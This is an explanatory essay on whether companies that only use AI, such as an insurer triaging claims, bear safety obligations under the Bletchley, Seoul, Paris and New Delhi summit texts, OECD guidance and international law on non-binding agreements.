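# Do companies that use AI, and not only those that develop it, have safety obligations under international AI declarations?

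## Who are the corporate users of AI, and what is an international AI declaration?

An international AI declaration is a text in which governments set out shared aims for artificial intelligence without taking on legal duties. The best known is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed at Bletchley Park in England. It came out of the first of four global summits, which Nolan (2026) lists in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*: Bletchley on 1–2 November 2023, Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, Paris on 10–11 February 2025 and New Delhi on 18–19 February 2026. (The New Delhi dates are the ones in the declaration's title. The event around it ran from 16 to 21 February, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).)

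The governments at Bletchley worried most about the most capable AI models, and therefore about the few organisations able to build them. Most companies that work with AI don't build models. A bank buys software that screens loan applications, a hospital licenses a tool that drafts discharge letters, and a retailer puts a chatbot on its website. Each is a corporate user, meaning a company that uses AI made by others in its own operations, products or services. The full term is "downstream corporate user", because in the industry "upstream" means towards the chips, data and models, and "downstream" means towards the people whom AI affects.

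Whether corporate users have any obligations under the declarations depends partly on what governments wrote and partly on what the words mean. Different texts use different terms for the same company, one central verb has two meanings, and "obligation" can refer to quite different things.

### From the model to the claims desk

Suppose a developer, meaning an organisation that trains or builds an AI model or system, sets out to make a large language model. Its staff collect and clean an enormous amount of text, then run the first and most expensive stage of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, that stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Other firms label data for the developer,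 rent it computing power, sell it hardware and lend it money.

The developer then decides how to make the model available. It can publish the weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and alter them, or it can keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. In this example, it sells access, and a software vendor buys a licence.

The vendor wants a product for insurance companies. It pays the developer to train the model further on several years of old claim files, which is called fine-tuning. This makes the vendor a downstream modifier, a company that alters another company's model before using or selling it. The vendor also writes software around the model, such as a filter for unwanted outputs, a connection to the customer's database and a screen for the claims staff. It then sells the whole system, of which the model is one component. OpenAI's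 ChatGPT is likewise a system, made up of several models, including GPT-5, and a lot of other software.

An insurer buys the system and uses it to score each new claim and send it to one of three queues: immediate payment, a human adjuster or the fraud team. The insurer did not train any of it, but its managers make decisions that neither the vendor nor the developer could make for them. They decide the cut-off scores, which kinds of policy to include, whether an adjuster may overrule the score and what to tell customers. A policyholder who files a claim for a leaking roof has a contract with the insurer and has probably never heard of the vendor or the developer.

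Suppose that claims from one district go to the fraud team far more often than they should. The cause might be the original training data, or the vendor's fine-tuning if the old files reflect past adjusters' suspicion of that district. Or the insurer may have set the cut-off too low, or its staff may have stopped checking the scores, which researchers call automation bias. The developer can retrain the model but knows nothing about the district. The insurer can see the pattern in its records and switch the system off immediately, but it cannot repair the model. Much of the disagreement over each company's obligations comes from this mismatch between knowledge and control.

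The firms in this story make up an AI value chain. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, sorts such firms into three groups by activity in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). The first group supplies data, computing power, hardware and finance. The second designs, builds, adapts, tests, releases or runs AI systems for customers, and includes both the developer and the vendor. The third uses AI systems, and explicitly includes financial institutions and makers and sellers of non-technology goods. The insurer belongs to this third group.

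The OECD warns that one company can belong to several of these groups. If the insurer's own data team fine-tunes the model on last year's claims, the insurer becomes a downstream modifier, and the OECD's second group could cover it for that activity. Other definitions are broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI developer in its glossary as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems, and a "downstream AI developer" as one that builds systems, applications or services by integrating other people's models. Read literally, that could cover a retailer whose two programmers connected a licensed model to the returns page. The expectations that apply to a company therefore depend more on what it does with the model than on what it calls itself.

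### Two meanings of "deploy"

Much of the confusion about corporate users comes from the verb "deploy", which can mean either releasing an AI system for others to use or using one in one's own business. The OECD points out this difference in an endnote. Its own AI principles use the first sense, while the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses the second, under which a deployer is roughly anyone who uses an AI system professionally. The OECD adds that the Act's deployer is closer to what the OECD's guidance calls a user.

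The sentence "Deployers should test an AI system for serious risks before deployment" applies to different companies depending on the sense of "deployer." In the release sense, the developer should test the model before selling access, and the vendor should test the claims product before putting it on the market, but the sentence doesn't apply to the insurer. In the business sense, the insurer should test the system on its own claims before any policyholder's money depends on it, and the sentence applies to the developer only if it also uses the system itself. Developers do sometimes use their own models internally, which makes them deployers in both senses.

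International texts commonly use "deploy" to mean either releasing an AI system or using one. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in the policy database AGORA, 16 AI companies promised to assess the risks of their most capable models before deploying them, meaning before release. The *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, which Canada's industry department (ISED) prepared for the G7, defines a deployer as a business that integrates an AI system and uses it in a specific context. But the toolkit also reproduces earlier G7 principles for developers, in which "deployment" appears next to "placement on the market" and is closer in meaning to release.

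When a declaration lists "use" as a separate step after "deploy", as the Bletchley Declaration does, "deploy" most likely means release. If "use" is not listed, only the surrounding text can show what "deploy" means.

### What counts as frontier AI

Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from translation to programming. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* uses a slightly broader definition that also includes some specialised AI whose capabilities could cause harm. In the AGORA copy of the Seoul commitments, the companies' definition includes only general-purpose models and systems.

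A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it in 2026, although it has not become any safer. The definition also depends entirely on what a model can do, not on how it is used. The vendor in the example might build its claims product on the newest model, or on a two-year-old model at a small fraction of the price. That choice may make no difference to a policyholder whose claim has gone to the wrong queue, but it determines whether a text that covers only frontier AI applies.

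### From declarations to laws

A declaration is the least binding of the instruments that governments and companies use for AI. The others, from least to most binding, are promises by companies, recommendations that governments agree inside an international organisation, treaties and national laws. The Seoul commitments are promises by companies. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024.

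| Instrument | Who agrees it | Whom it addresses | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Governments | Mainly governments; companies in general terms | Criticism; no legal penalty |
| Company pledge | Companies, often at a government's invitation | The companies that sign | Bad publicity; calls for binding rules |
| Intergovernmental recommendation | Governments within an organisation | Governments, and often companies as well | Criticism; in some cases a complaint procedure |
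| Treaty | States that join | Those states; companies mostly through national law | Whatever the treaty provides; claims between states |
| National law (including EU law) | Legislatures | Companies and public bodies within its reach | Fines, orders, lawsuits |

The order is rough, since a detailed pledge with a deadline may change a company's behaviour more than a vague treaty does. But the last column matters a great deal to an insurer's lawyers, and the insurer itself faces much risk of a penalty only under the bottom row.

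Political declarations make it fairly clear that they are voluntary. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), posted by India's embassy in Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times in a few pages.

Pledges apply only to the companies that sign them. The first 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments were technology companies such as Google, OpenAI, Samsung and Mistral AI, and more organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Amazon, one of the first 16, also runs warehouses and sells groceries, but its commitments cover only the frontier models and systems that it develops and deploys. The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), made at the same summit and available in the World and Japan Database, is slightly more relevant to corporate users. Its signatories acknowledged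 their responsibilities in "applying novel AI technologies" as well as in providing them, but they signed "as technology companies".

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) describes an early case of signatories falling short. Four large developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit to open their systems to testing before release, but about six months later, according to Politico, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the government replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". This is only one reported episode, but it shows how little a government may do when a company is late with a voluntary promise.

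Recommendations carry more weight. Those of the OECD are not legally binding, but governments that adhere to them make a political commitment, and other members expect them to do their best to follow them. OECD governments also issue guidelines that recommend standards of conduct to multinational companies on technology, labour, the environment and other areas. Anyone who thinks a company has ignored these guidelines can take the case to a National Contact Point, an office that each participating government maintains. The office cannot fine anyone, but according to the OECD it offers mediation, must publish a final statement and may make recommendations to the company.

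Even non-binding agreements can have legal consequences. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, is studying such agreements, and its first report on the subject cautions against assuming that they have no legal effect. The work is unfinished. In June, Fife (2026) presented the results of the commission's drafting committee and introduced five draft conclusions for provisional adoption. The more important effect in practice is probably that legislatures gradually borrow from non-binding rules, which lawyers call soft law. The OECD observes that laws increasingly incorporate its expectations about due diligence, a company's continuing process of finding, preventing and remedying harm connected with its business. The law firm Freshfields points to the EU AI Act and the EU's directive on corporate due diligence as binding rules that now address some of the same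 matters.

### Three senses of "obligation"

Someone at the insurer proposes a quarterly comparison of how often the system sends claims from each district to the fraud team. Does the insurer have an obligation to do this comparison?

An insurer has a legal duty to do something if a regulator or a court can make it do that, or can penalise it for the results of not doing so. Whether they can depends on where the insurer operates. The duty need not come from a law about AI, since a country's ordinary rules on discrimination or insurance may be enough.

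A company that uses AI faces a political expectation if governments have jointly stated that companies in its position should look for harm from the AI they use. Nobody can sue over the expectation itself, but customers, investors and campaigners can judge the company by it, and legislators can use it as a draft for laws. The OECD distinguishes governments' recommendations to companies from legal liability and enforcement.

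A moral responsibility can exist without a declaration or a statute. It rests on an argument, for instance that the insurer chose the system, saves money by using it, and could find the error at little cost while the policyholder could not. People can reject the argument, and companies do, but they have to give reasons beyond the absence of a signature or a statute.

Summit texts often blur the line between moral, political and legal obligations. When governments at Bletchley assigned a "particularly strong responsibility" to those who develop frontier AI, they used moral language to state a political expectation and created no legal duty. A company can therefore be right that the Bletchley Declaration does not bind it in law, and still need to ask whether it has political or moral obligations.

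## What does the Bletchley Declaration ask of companies that only use AI?

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* uses the word "companies" once, in a list. Whether the text places any political expectation on a bank or a retailer depends on how one reads that list and a few other passages about who should make AI safe.

### What the governments wrote

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU begin by affirming that AI should be "designed, developed, deployed, and used, in a manner that is safe". The word "used" matters most to corporate users, because it shows that the governments cared about more than how developers build and release models. But the governments don't say who should ensure that use is safe, so an insurer can't tell from this sentence what they want insurers to do.

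The next two paragraphs are more relevant to the insurer's business. The Declaration says that AI is "already deployed across many domains of daily life", and its examples include health, education, justice, housing and employment. Although the opening sentence treats deployment and use as separate steps, "deployed" here has its business sense, that landlords, employers and hospitals have put AI to work. It can hardly mean only that developers have released their models. The Declaration adds that AI poses significant risks in these domains, and it lists matters that need attention, including fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias mitigation and data protection.

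The decisions of a company that uses AI affect nearly all of these issues. An insurer makes a decision about fairness when it sets the score above which a claim goes to the fraud team, and one about human oversight when it lets an adjuster overrule the score. The governments call these issues "critically important" and urgent, but again they do not say who must address them.

From this point most of the Declaration is about frontier AI, and the risks it covers change to deliberate misuse, loss of control, and dangers in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. This part includes the sentence that mentions companies, which says that all actors "have a role to play in ensuring the safety of AI" and that nations, international forums and initiatives, companies, civil society and academia "will need to work together". The rest of that paragraph is about the digital divide and help for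 developing countries, so it does not explain what the companies' role is.

The word "responsibility" also appears only once, in the following paragraph. In that sentence, the Declaration first concedes that safety "must be considered across the AI lifecycle", which is its only use of "must". It then says that those who develop frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems", through means such as safety testing and evaluations. The governments next encourage "all relevant actors" to be transparent and accountable about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities.

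The relevant actors are presumably those who have such plans or ought to have them, and in November 2023 that mostly meant a few developers. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) welcomed the passage as a call to the actors developing frontier AI, whom he described as mainly well-resourced technology companies and the governments of the countries that house them. The phrase could be stretched to include companies that use AI, because the plans are also supposed to cover the "associated effects" of harmful capabilities, and a bank that lets a frontier model move customers' money may notice effects that the developer never sees. This reading isn't absurd, but few banks have plans to measure what a model is capable of, and the governments' main worries in the sentence are misuse and loss of control.

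The Declaration closes with an agenda for governments to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks and develop policies in each country to address them. The only company action it mentions is "increased transparency by private actors developing frontier AI capabilities". The agenda includes no plans for companies that only use AI, although any such plans would have belonged there.

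### Does "companies" include every business that uses AI?

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit, the British corporate governance magazine Board Agenda described the Declaration as a warning to "all companies intending to use the technology" that they have a part in managing its risks. The magazine expected the word "companies" to prompt "downstream corporate users" to consider how they would supervise the AI in their businesses and apply it without bias.

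The article also collected advice for such companies. Peter Swabey, policy and research director at the governance institute CGI, wanted boards to set up a framework for AI with clear roles and responsibilities, add policies and procedures for its risks and opportunities, and review all of these regularly. Jamie Lyons of the accountancy body ACCA stressed transparency, privacy and a legal framework for liability. The Institute of Business Ethics warned that chief executives would put themselves "at risk" unless they appointed specialists to advise on ethical use. Unnamed observers suggested that companies disclose where and why they use AI, check the data behind AI decisions, give people a way to challenge those decisions, and make sure the outputs are fair.

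None of this advice comes from the governments, and the Declaration contains no disclosure rule or appeals process. CGI issued its warning to boards some days before the Declaration existed, and the magazine presented the most specific steps as speculation about how users of AI might act on the Bletchley principles. The advice is still sensible and fits the Declaration's list of concerns quite well, and an insurer could act on most of it within a few months.

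Board Agenda has a good case on the narrower point that the word "companies" covers corporate users. The governments wrote "companies" without qualification, but when they meant developers, they wrote "actors developing frontier AI capabilities" or "private actors developing frontier AI capabilities". Readers of legal and diplomatic texts normally assume that a change of wording reflects a change of meaning. The other terms in the list are also general, since "academia" covers more than computer science departments. The sentence also concerns the safety of AI in general, not just frontier AI.

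The UK government's later paraphrases give slight further support to reading "companies" as including those that only use AI. Its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) and the statement ministers made a week later, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), both use "businesses" where the Declaration uses "companies". "Businesses" would be an odd word for only half a dozen AI laboratories. But this is weak evidence, because both paraphrases attribute to the Declaration a sentence it does not contain, that no single part of society can address the impacts of frontier AI alone. They thereby limit the subject to frontier AI while broadening the range of groups involved.

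### Or only developers, with a role and no duty?

A narrow reading of the Declaration relies on the context of the summit rather than on dictionary definitions. The British government called a summit on frontier AI and invited the firms that build it. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries agreed with the roundtable chairs, four of the first day's eight sessions were about what a particular group should do: frontier developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists. No session was about what companies that use AI should do. The closest was a roundtable on integrating frontier AI into society, where participants discussed clarifying how existing privacy and liability rules apply and evaluating models in the context of their real use. The conclusion of the scientists' session was that the burden of proof on safety "should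 remain with the vendors of AI".

Governments described the Declaration in similar terms. A UK government press release presented it as an effort to ensure that AI is "developed and deployed" safely, leaving out "used". The Australian Government said it highlights the need for governments to work together on the risks. Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown, lawyers at Allen & Overy, soon observed in *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* that the responsibilities of businesses that use and deploy AI had not received the same detailed treatment as those of developers. They also reported that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spoke about developers at the closing press conference. He said AI companies had a "moral responsibility" to develop their systems safely, but insisted that testing those systems was primarily the government's job.

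The narrow reading rests partly on the claim that "companies" means developers. Given the summit's history, the delegates may well have been thinking of developers, but the Declaration doesn't limit the word to them. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the paragraphs on housing, employment and health, where developers don't make most of the decisions. The organisers' priorities explain why the Declaration contains so little about corporate users, but they don't show that the governments meant to leave those users out.

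The other claim, that having "a role to play" is not the same as having a duty, is much harder to dispute. The same sentence gives civil society and academia a role, and nobody concludes that a university breaches the Bletchley Declaration if its researchers ignore AI safety. The listed actors "will need" only to work together, which a company could do by answering a regulator's questionnaire, or arguably by doing nothing until asked.

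So an insurer is probably among the "companies" in the list, and its place there costs it very little.

### A strong responsibility for some, a weaker one for others?

The phrase "particularly strong responsibility" gives a third reason to think the declaration applies to companies that only use AI. Governments that single out frontier developers in this way seem to assume that others have a responsibility too, only a weaker one. The start of the sentence supports this reading, because the governments first acknowledge that safety matters across the whole lifecycle of AI and then turn to developers as a special case. That order would be strange if nobody else in the lifecycle had any responsibility.

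This inference rests on what people normally mean, not on what the words strictly entail. Adding "and their customers have none" to the governments' sentence would sound odd but would not contradict it. Because the sentence only suggests that customers have a responsibility, it is a poor basis for accusing them of neglecting it.

A more awkward problem is that the phrase refers to the safety of "these AI systems", meaning frontier systems. Any weaker responsibility it implies for others would also be limited to those systems, so a hospital that uses AI to write discharge letters would share it only while the AI was one of the newest models. The comparison may also not be with companies that use AI. The governments could have been comparing frontier developers with developers of less capable models, or with the other actors listed in the Declaration's previous paragraph, which include governments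 themselves.

The comparative reading makes it plausible that corporate users have some weaker responsibility, but even if the inference holds, it doesn't establish what that responsibility consists of. The Declaration tells developers to use safety testing and evaluations, and a corporate user cannot simply do less of the same. A retailer with a licensed chatbot has no sensible way to test the underlying model for dangerous knowledge of biology, and no particular reason to. It can instead test the chatbot on its own returns policy, limit what the chatbot may promise, and read the complaints.

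### The statement that names users

A smaller group met at Bletchley Park on 2 November to discuss testing, and the record of that meeting is more direct. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the outcomes, participants acknowledged that responsibility for the safety of frontier systems is shared across the life cycle. Developers have to design and run safety tests and provide the technical means of reducing risks. Governments are responsible for the overall framework, including standards. The participants also gave others a share of responsibility for using these systems safely, including "deployers and users".

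This supplies much of what the Declaration lacks. It names users, uses the word "responsibility" rather than "role", and distinguishes making a system safe from using it safely, which roughly matches what developers and corporate users can each control. It also largely confirms the comparative reading of "particularly strong", because ten of the governments that had agreed to the Declaration a day earlier now openly acknowledged what that phrase had only suggested.

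The terms "deployer" and "users" are loose. Elsewhere in the statement "deployed" means released, as when the participants call for tests before and after models "are deployed", so a "deployer" may be the firm that puts a model on the market. "Users" could mean companies, individuals who type into a chatbot, or both. An insurer that runs claims through a frontier model would count as one or the other on any reasonable interpretation, since it is a user in the ordinary sense and a deployer in the legal sense.

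The statement carries less weight than the Declaration. It is the chair's account of what participants acknowledged in one session. The governments behind it were those of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the EU. That leaves out 18 of the 28 countries that had agreed to the Declaration, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. Much of the Declaration's appeal was that both the United States and China had agreed to it, which is not true of the statement.

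The companies in the session were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. All of them supply AI, so they had an interest in a sentence that gives their customers part of the responsibility. No bank, hospital group or retailer was there. The sentence may still be right, and governments also took part, but an insurer could fairly object that its suppliers had agreed on its responsibilities without asking it.

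Like the passage on developers, the statement covers only frontier systems. The participants did not say what safe use involves, and everything they planned afterwards, from shared test methods to new safety institutes, was work for governments and developers.

The chair's summary of the whole summit records one idea that would have given corporate users more to do. Participants discussed the need to test AI systems for safety in deployment as well as in development, because some risks depend on the context in which a system operates. They gave the example of AI in critical infrastructure, which they suggested should have "an infallible off-switch". A power company that uses a model to balance its grid would have to install and test that switch itself, or at least require its supplier to provide one. The UK government listed this among the more ambitious policies that participants had discussed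 and meant to return to at future sessions.

### Why the Declaration creates no legal duty

None of these readings creates a legal duty for companies that only use AI. The governments did not intend to bind themselves in law through the declaration, and no company is a party to it.

A document's title does not determine whether it is binding under international law, so a declaration can be binding. The leading case concerns a joint communiqué that the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey issued at a press conference in Brussels on 31 May 1975. Neither of them signed or initialled it. It recorded that they had "decided" that the problems between their countries should be resolved peacefully, and that the dispute over the continental shelf of the Aegean Sea should go to the International Court of Justice. Greece brought the case on its own the following year, arguing that the communiqué had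 committed both countries to accept the court's jurisdiction. Turkey replied that a joint communiqué was not an agreement under international law.

The International Court of Justice (1978) rejected Turkey's general point, because it knew of no rule that prevents a communiqué from being a binding agreement. It held that whether a text is binding depends above all on its "actual terms" and the particular circumstances in which it was drawn up. Applying that test, the judges found by 12 votes to 2 that they had no jurisdiction over Greece's case, because the prime ministers had made no immediate and unconditional commitment to accept a case that one side brought alone. In the months before Brussels, Turkey had been willing to go to court only jointly, after the two sides had negotiated a special agreement that defined the dispute. The communiqué also provided for another meeting of experts,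 which made little sense if both countries had already accepted an immediate lawsuit.

A recent judgment supports the same conclusion, although the document at issue looked very much like a treaty. In *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025), Gabon relied on a "Convention" that it said the two countries' presidents had signed at Bata in 1974. The text ceded territory, recognised sovereignty over islands and described a maritime boundary, and the United Nations had published it in its treaty series. The International Court of Justice nevertheless concluded that it was not a treaty with the force of law between the two countries. The Court explained that a treaty requires an intention to be legally bound, which can be found in the document's terms, the circumstances of its making and the parties' later conduct. The two countries had never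 carried out the text. For more than two decades they had kept negotiating about questions it supposedly settled, and neither had invoked it in those talks.

By the same tests, the Bletchley Declaration is clearly not legally binding. In it, the governments "affirm", "welcome", "recognise", "note", "encourage" and "resolve". The strongest verb, "resolve", introduces promises to cooperate, to support a research network and to keep talking. Greece lost its case even though the text it relied on said "decided". The Declaration has no clause on ratification, entry into force or the settlement of disputes, and it ends with a list of the countries "represented". It also notes twice that national circumstances and legal frameworks differ, which leaves each government free to decide whether and how to regulate companies.

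The circumstances also fit the reading that the Declaration is not legally binding. A week after the summit, the British government told Parliament that the Declaration contained "common goals and shared principles". In *The Bletchley Declaration*, a lawyer's note from the same month, O'Keeffe (2023) called it a "non-binding commitment" without real "legislative teeth". During the summit, several participants suggested that existing voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing, which implies that they did not yet have one.

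One possible objection is that the Declaration nowhere states that it is non-binding, whereas the New Delhi declaration of 2026 repeatedly uses the word "voluntary". Fife, in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (2026), reported that some members of the International Law Commission warned against inferring from the absence of such a clause that a text is binding. Under the draft conclusions that the commission provisionally adopted this year, the participants' intention is decisive, and an agreement is not binding unless they intended to be legally bound (Santalova, *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*). The missing clause therefore does not by itself settle whether the Declaration is binding, and the other evidence all suggests that it is not.

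The second reason is that the Bletchley Declaration would not bind companies even if a court found it to be a treaty. Its parties would be the 28 countries and the EU, plus New Zealand, which joined in October 2024. A closing note extends the words "governments" and "countries" to international organisations, which covers the EU, but nothing extends them to companies. The parties would owe one another whatever the text requires, such as support for research on frontier safety. An insurer in Munich or Nairobi would have no obligations under it until its own country's legislature passed a law, and nor would Google or OpenAI, whose representatives were at Bletchley. Neither the "particularly strong responsibility" of frontier developers nor the "role" of a retailer is a legal duty.

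### What is left without a legal duty

Companies that only use AI face a limited political expectation. Governments have jointly stated that they want AI used safely, that companies, among others, have a role in this, and that fairness, accountability and human oversight need urgent attention in areas such as employment and health. Ten of these governments and the EU have also acknowledged that users have responsibility for the safe use of frontier systems.

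The Declaration can still help in an argument. Suppose two insurers use the same claims software. One compares every quarter how often the system sends claims from each district to the fraud team, and the other has never checked. A consumer group that criticises the second insurer can cite the Declaration to show that governments regard bias in everyday AI as a problem and companies as part of the solution. If the insurer replies that the governments were thinking of OpenAI, it has to explain why the Declaration includes the words "used" and "companies". But the group can't show that the insurer has broken a commitment, because the insurer made none. Nor can it show that the governments had quarterly comparisons in mind, because they set no standard of safe use.

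The indirect legal effects of non-binding agreements matter little for such a company. The commission's definition covers texts that create no rights or obligations "as such", and Fife explained that this wording leaves room for other consequences. For instance, states' non-binding agreements can count as evidence of how they understand an existing treaty. According to Santalova, members of the commission also mentioned that these agreements may help form customary law or serve as a step towards a treaty, but were more cautious about whether a state might have to stand by a position it took in one. Nearly all of these effects concern relations between states, so any obligation on an insurer would still realistically come through its own country's legislature.

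BIICL's *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration*, a legal commentary, argues that a political declaration may still shape expectations, arguments and the behaviour of institutions even if it leaves the European Convention on Human Rights formally unchanged, and that states can be expected to cite it in court. But the Chisinau Declaration concerns a binding treaty with its own court, while the Bletchley Declaration has no treaty or court behind it. The Bletchley Declaration also creates no body to monitor companies and sets no deadline for them to report, and the only follow-up it promises is another meeting of governments in 2024.

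## Did later summits close the gap between developers and users?

Governments at Bletchley gave the developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" and gave everyone else a vague role. At the three summits since, they have narrowed that gap only once, in a sentence that ministers agreed in Seoul in May 2024. In Paris and New Delhi, they wrote little about the responsibilities of either developers or users and turned to the benefits of adopting AI. Employers that use AI made their own pledge around the time of the Paris summit, but the governments' joint statement doesn't mention it.

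### Seoul: leaders and ministers a day apart

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The same ten countries had acknowledged at Bletchley, in the session on testing, that "deployers and users" share responsibility for using frontier systems safely. In Seoul, the leaders left users out of their statement on responsibility. They recognised "the particular responsibility of organizations developing and deploying frontier AI" and, "in this regard", noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which only AI companies had made.

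An insurer that runs its claims through the newest model is probably not "deploying" it in the Declaration's sense. Elsewhere, the Declaration lists "design, development, deployment, and use" as separate steps, so deployment most likely means release. The reference to the companies' commitments suggests the same. "Developing and deploying" may even describe only organisations that do both.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU met at the AI Seoul Summit the next day. China, which had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, was not among them. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) begins its safety section with the risks of "the deployment and use of current and frontier AI models or systems". The ministers then encourage "all relevant actors", including organisations that develop and deploy current and frontier AI, to promote accountability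 and transparency by seeking to "assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts".

For companies that use AI, this is an advance on Bletchley. Because the ministers wrote "current" as well as "frontier", the text covers the claims software however old its model is. A bank or hospital can also find adverse impacts, unlike the harmful capabilities in the Bletchley text. A hospital can check whether its AI-drafted discharge letters leave out medicines, and an insurer can check which districts wait longest for their money. The word "remedy" suggests that the insurer should also put things right for the policyholders who waited.

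The word "deploying" is no clearer here than in the leaders' text, and the ministers also list use as a separate step. But they wrote "all relevant actors, including", so the organisations they name are only examples. They also begin with the risks of use, so it would be odd if they considered no user relevant. In a later paragraph on energy and resources, the ministers encourage "AI developers and deployers" to consider their environmental footprint, and companies to promote "the development and use" of efficient models. A retailer could act on that by choosing a smaller model to answer customers' questions about returns. The broad reading, which includes companies that use AI, is the better one, and it has more support here than the same reading of "companies" has at Bletchley.

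The ministers' wording at Seoul places only weak demands on companies that use AI. They "encourage" actors to "promote" accountability by "seeking to" assess and remedy harm, so an insurer could claim to have done this after one brief review of its referrals that found nothing. When the ministers use the word "responsibility" for companies, they reaffirm "the particular responsibility of developers" for the safety of frontier systems. They add that there is a "pressing need" to consider safety throughout the AI lifecycle, but do not say who should meet it.

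The ministers named industries that use AI only when discussing its benefits. They intend to support the adoption of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance to "revolutionize productivity" and reduce the burden on employees "while protecting rights and safety". This would include a warehouse operator that uses a model to plan shifts. The phrase about rights and safety is the only condition they attached, and it doesn't specify whether the employer or the government should protect them.

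### What companies promised in Seoul

The AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) apply only to the signatories' own frontier models and systems. A bank does not take on these commitments by licensing a signatory's model, and the developer's commitments do not cover how the bank runs its loan department.

The promises suit organisations that control training and release. Each signatory is to set thresholds above which it would consider a severe risk intolerable without further safeguards, monitor how close its models come to them, and explain how it will keep the risk below them. If it can't, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks covering these steps by the Paris summit. A bank can refuse to buy a dangerous model, but it can't stop the developer from releasing it to others.

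Corporate users do benefit from the commitments. The signatories agreed to consider the context in which their models will operate, along with foreseeable use and misuse, and to report publicly on each model's limitations and its "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". If a developer lists unsupervised decisions on insurance claims as inappropriate, and an insurer lets the model make them anyway, the insurer has broken no commitment, but it would struggle to claim that it had not been warned.

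The Seoul AI Business Pledge, which 14 companies made on 22 May 2024 and Cisco joined that August, comes closer to covering ordinary businesses that use AI but does not quite do so. One heading, in the copy in The World and Japan Database, refers to "responsible development and use of AI", but the most concrete promise under it, to set up internal governance and risk management, is for "AI development". The signatories will also "endeavor" to put safeguards in place during development, training and operation, of which operation is the closest to what a corporate user does. The pledge mentions traditional industries only as places where the signatories will help to "integrate AI", that is, as customers. The telephone companies KT and SK Telecom are perhaps the signatories most like corporate users, and the list includes no banks, hospitals or retailers.

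### Paris: a general statement and an employers' pledge

Fifty-eight countries signed the next summit's text, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), although Estonia appears twice among the 58 entries on the official list. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The only company among the signatories is Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download.

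The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) assigns no task to companies that use AI. The closest passage is a priority on "AI deployment that positively shapes the future of work and labour markets", where "deployment" clearly means the use of AI by businesses. But the follow-up is a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, which is work for researchers. Consumer protection is listed among the subjects that need "global reflection".

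The Paris statement treats developers the same way as users. It doesn't contain the word "responsibility", and the governments merely "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. In Seoul, ministers had planned to work with companies and others on thresholds for severe risk and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris, but the Paris statement doesn't mention thresholds. The gap between developers and users may look narrower in this text than in the Bletchley declaration because governments asked less of developers.

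The summit's more interesting text for corporate users is a pledge on trustworthy AI at work that employers made separately from the governments' statement. UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025) reports that more than 70 employers made the pledge, with commitments on collective bargaining, consultation with unions, training, and better labour standards in the AI supply chain. Piel (2025), in *Companies commit to responsible AI in the workplace*, counted six objectives, all meant to secure trust in how companies apply AI.

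The employers also agreed to measure their progress. The French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a trustworthy AI* (2025) provides for an international working group to propose "a limited list of indicators" by September 2025. The companies' first self-assessments could then go into a joint presentation at the G7 summit in France in 2026. No government text from the four summits sets such a timetable for companies that use AI.

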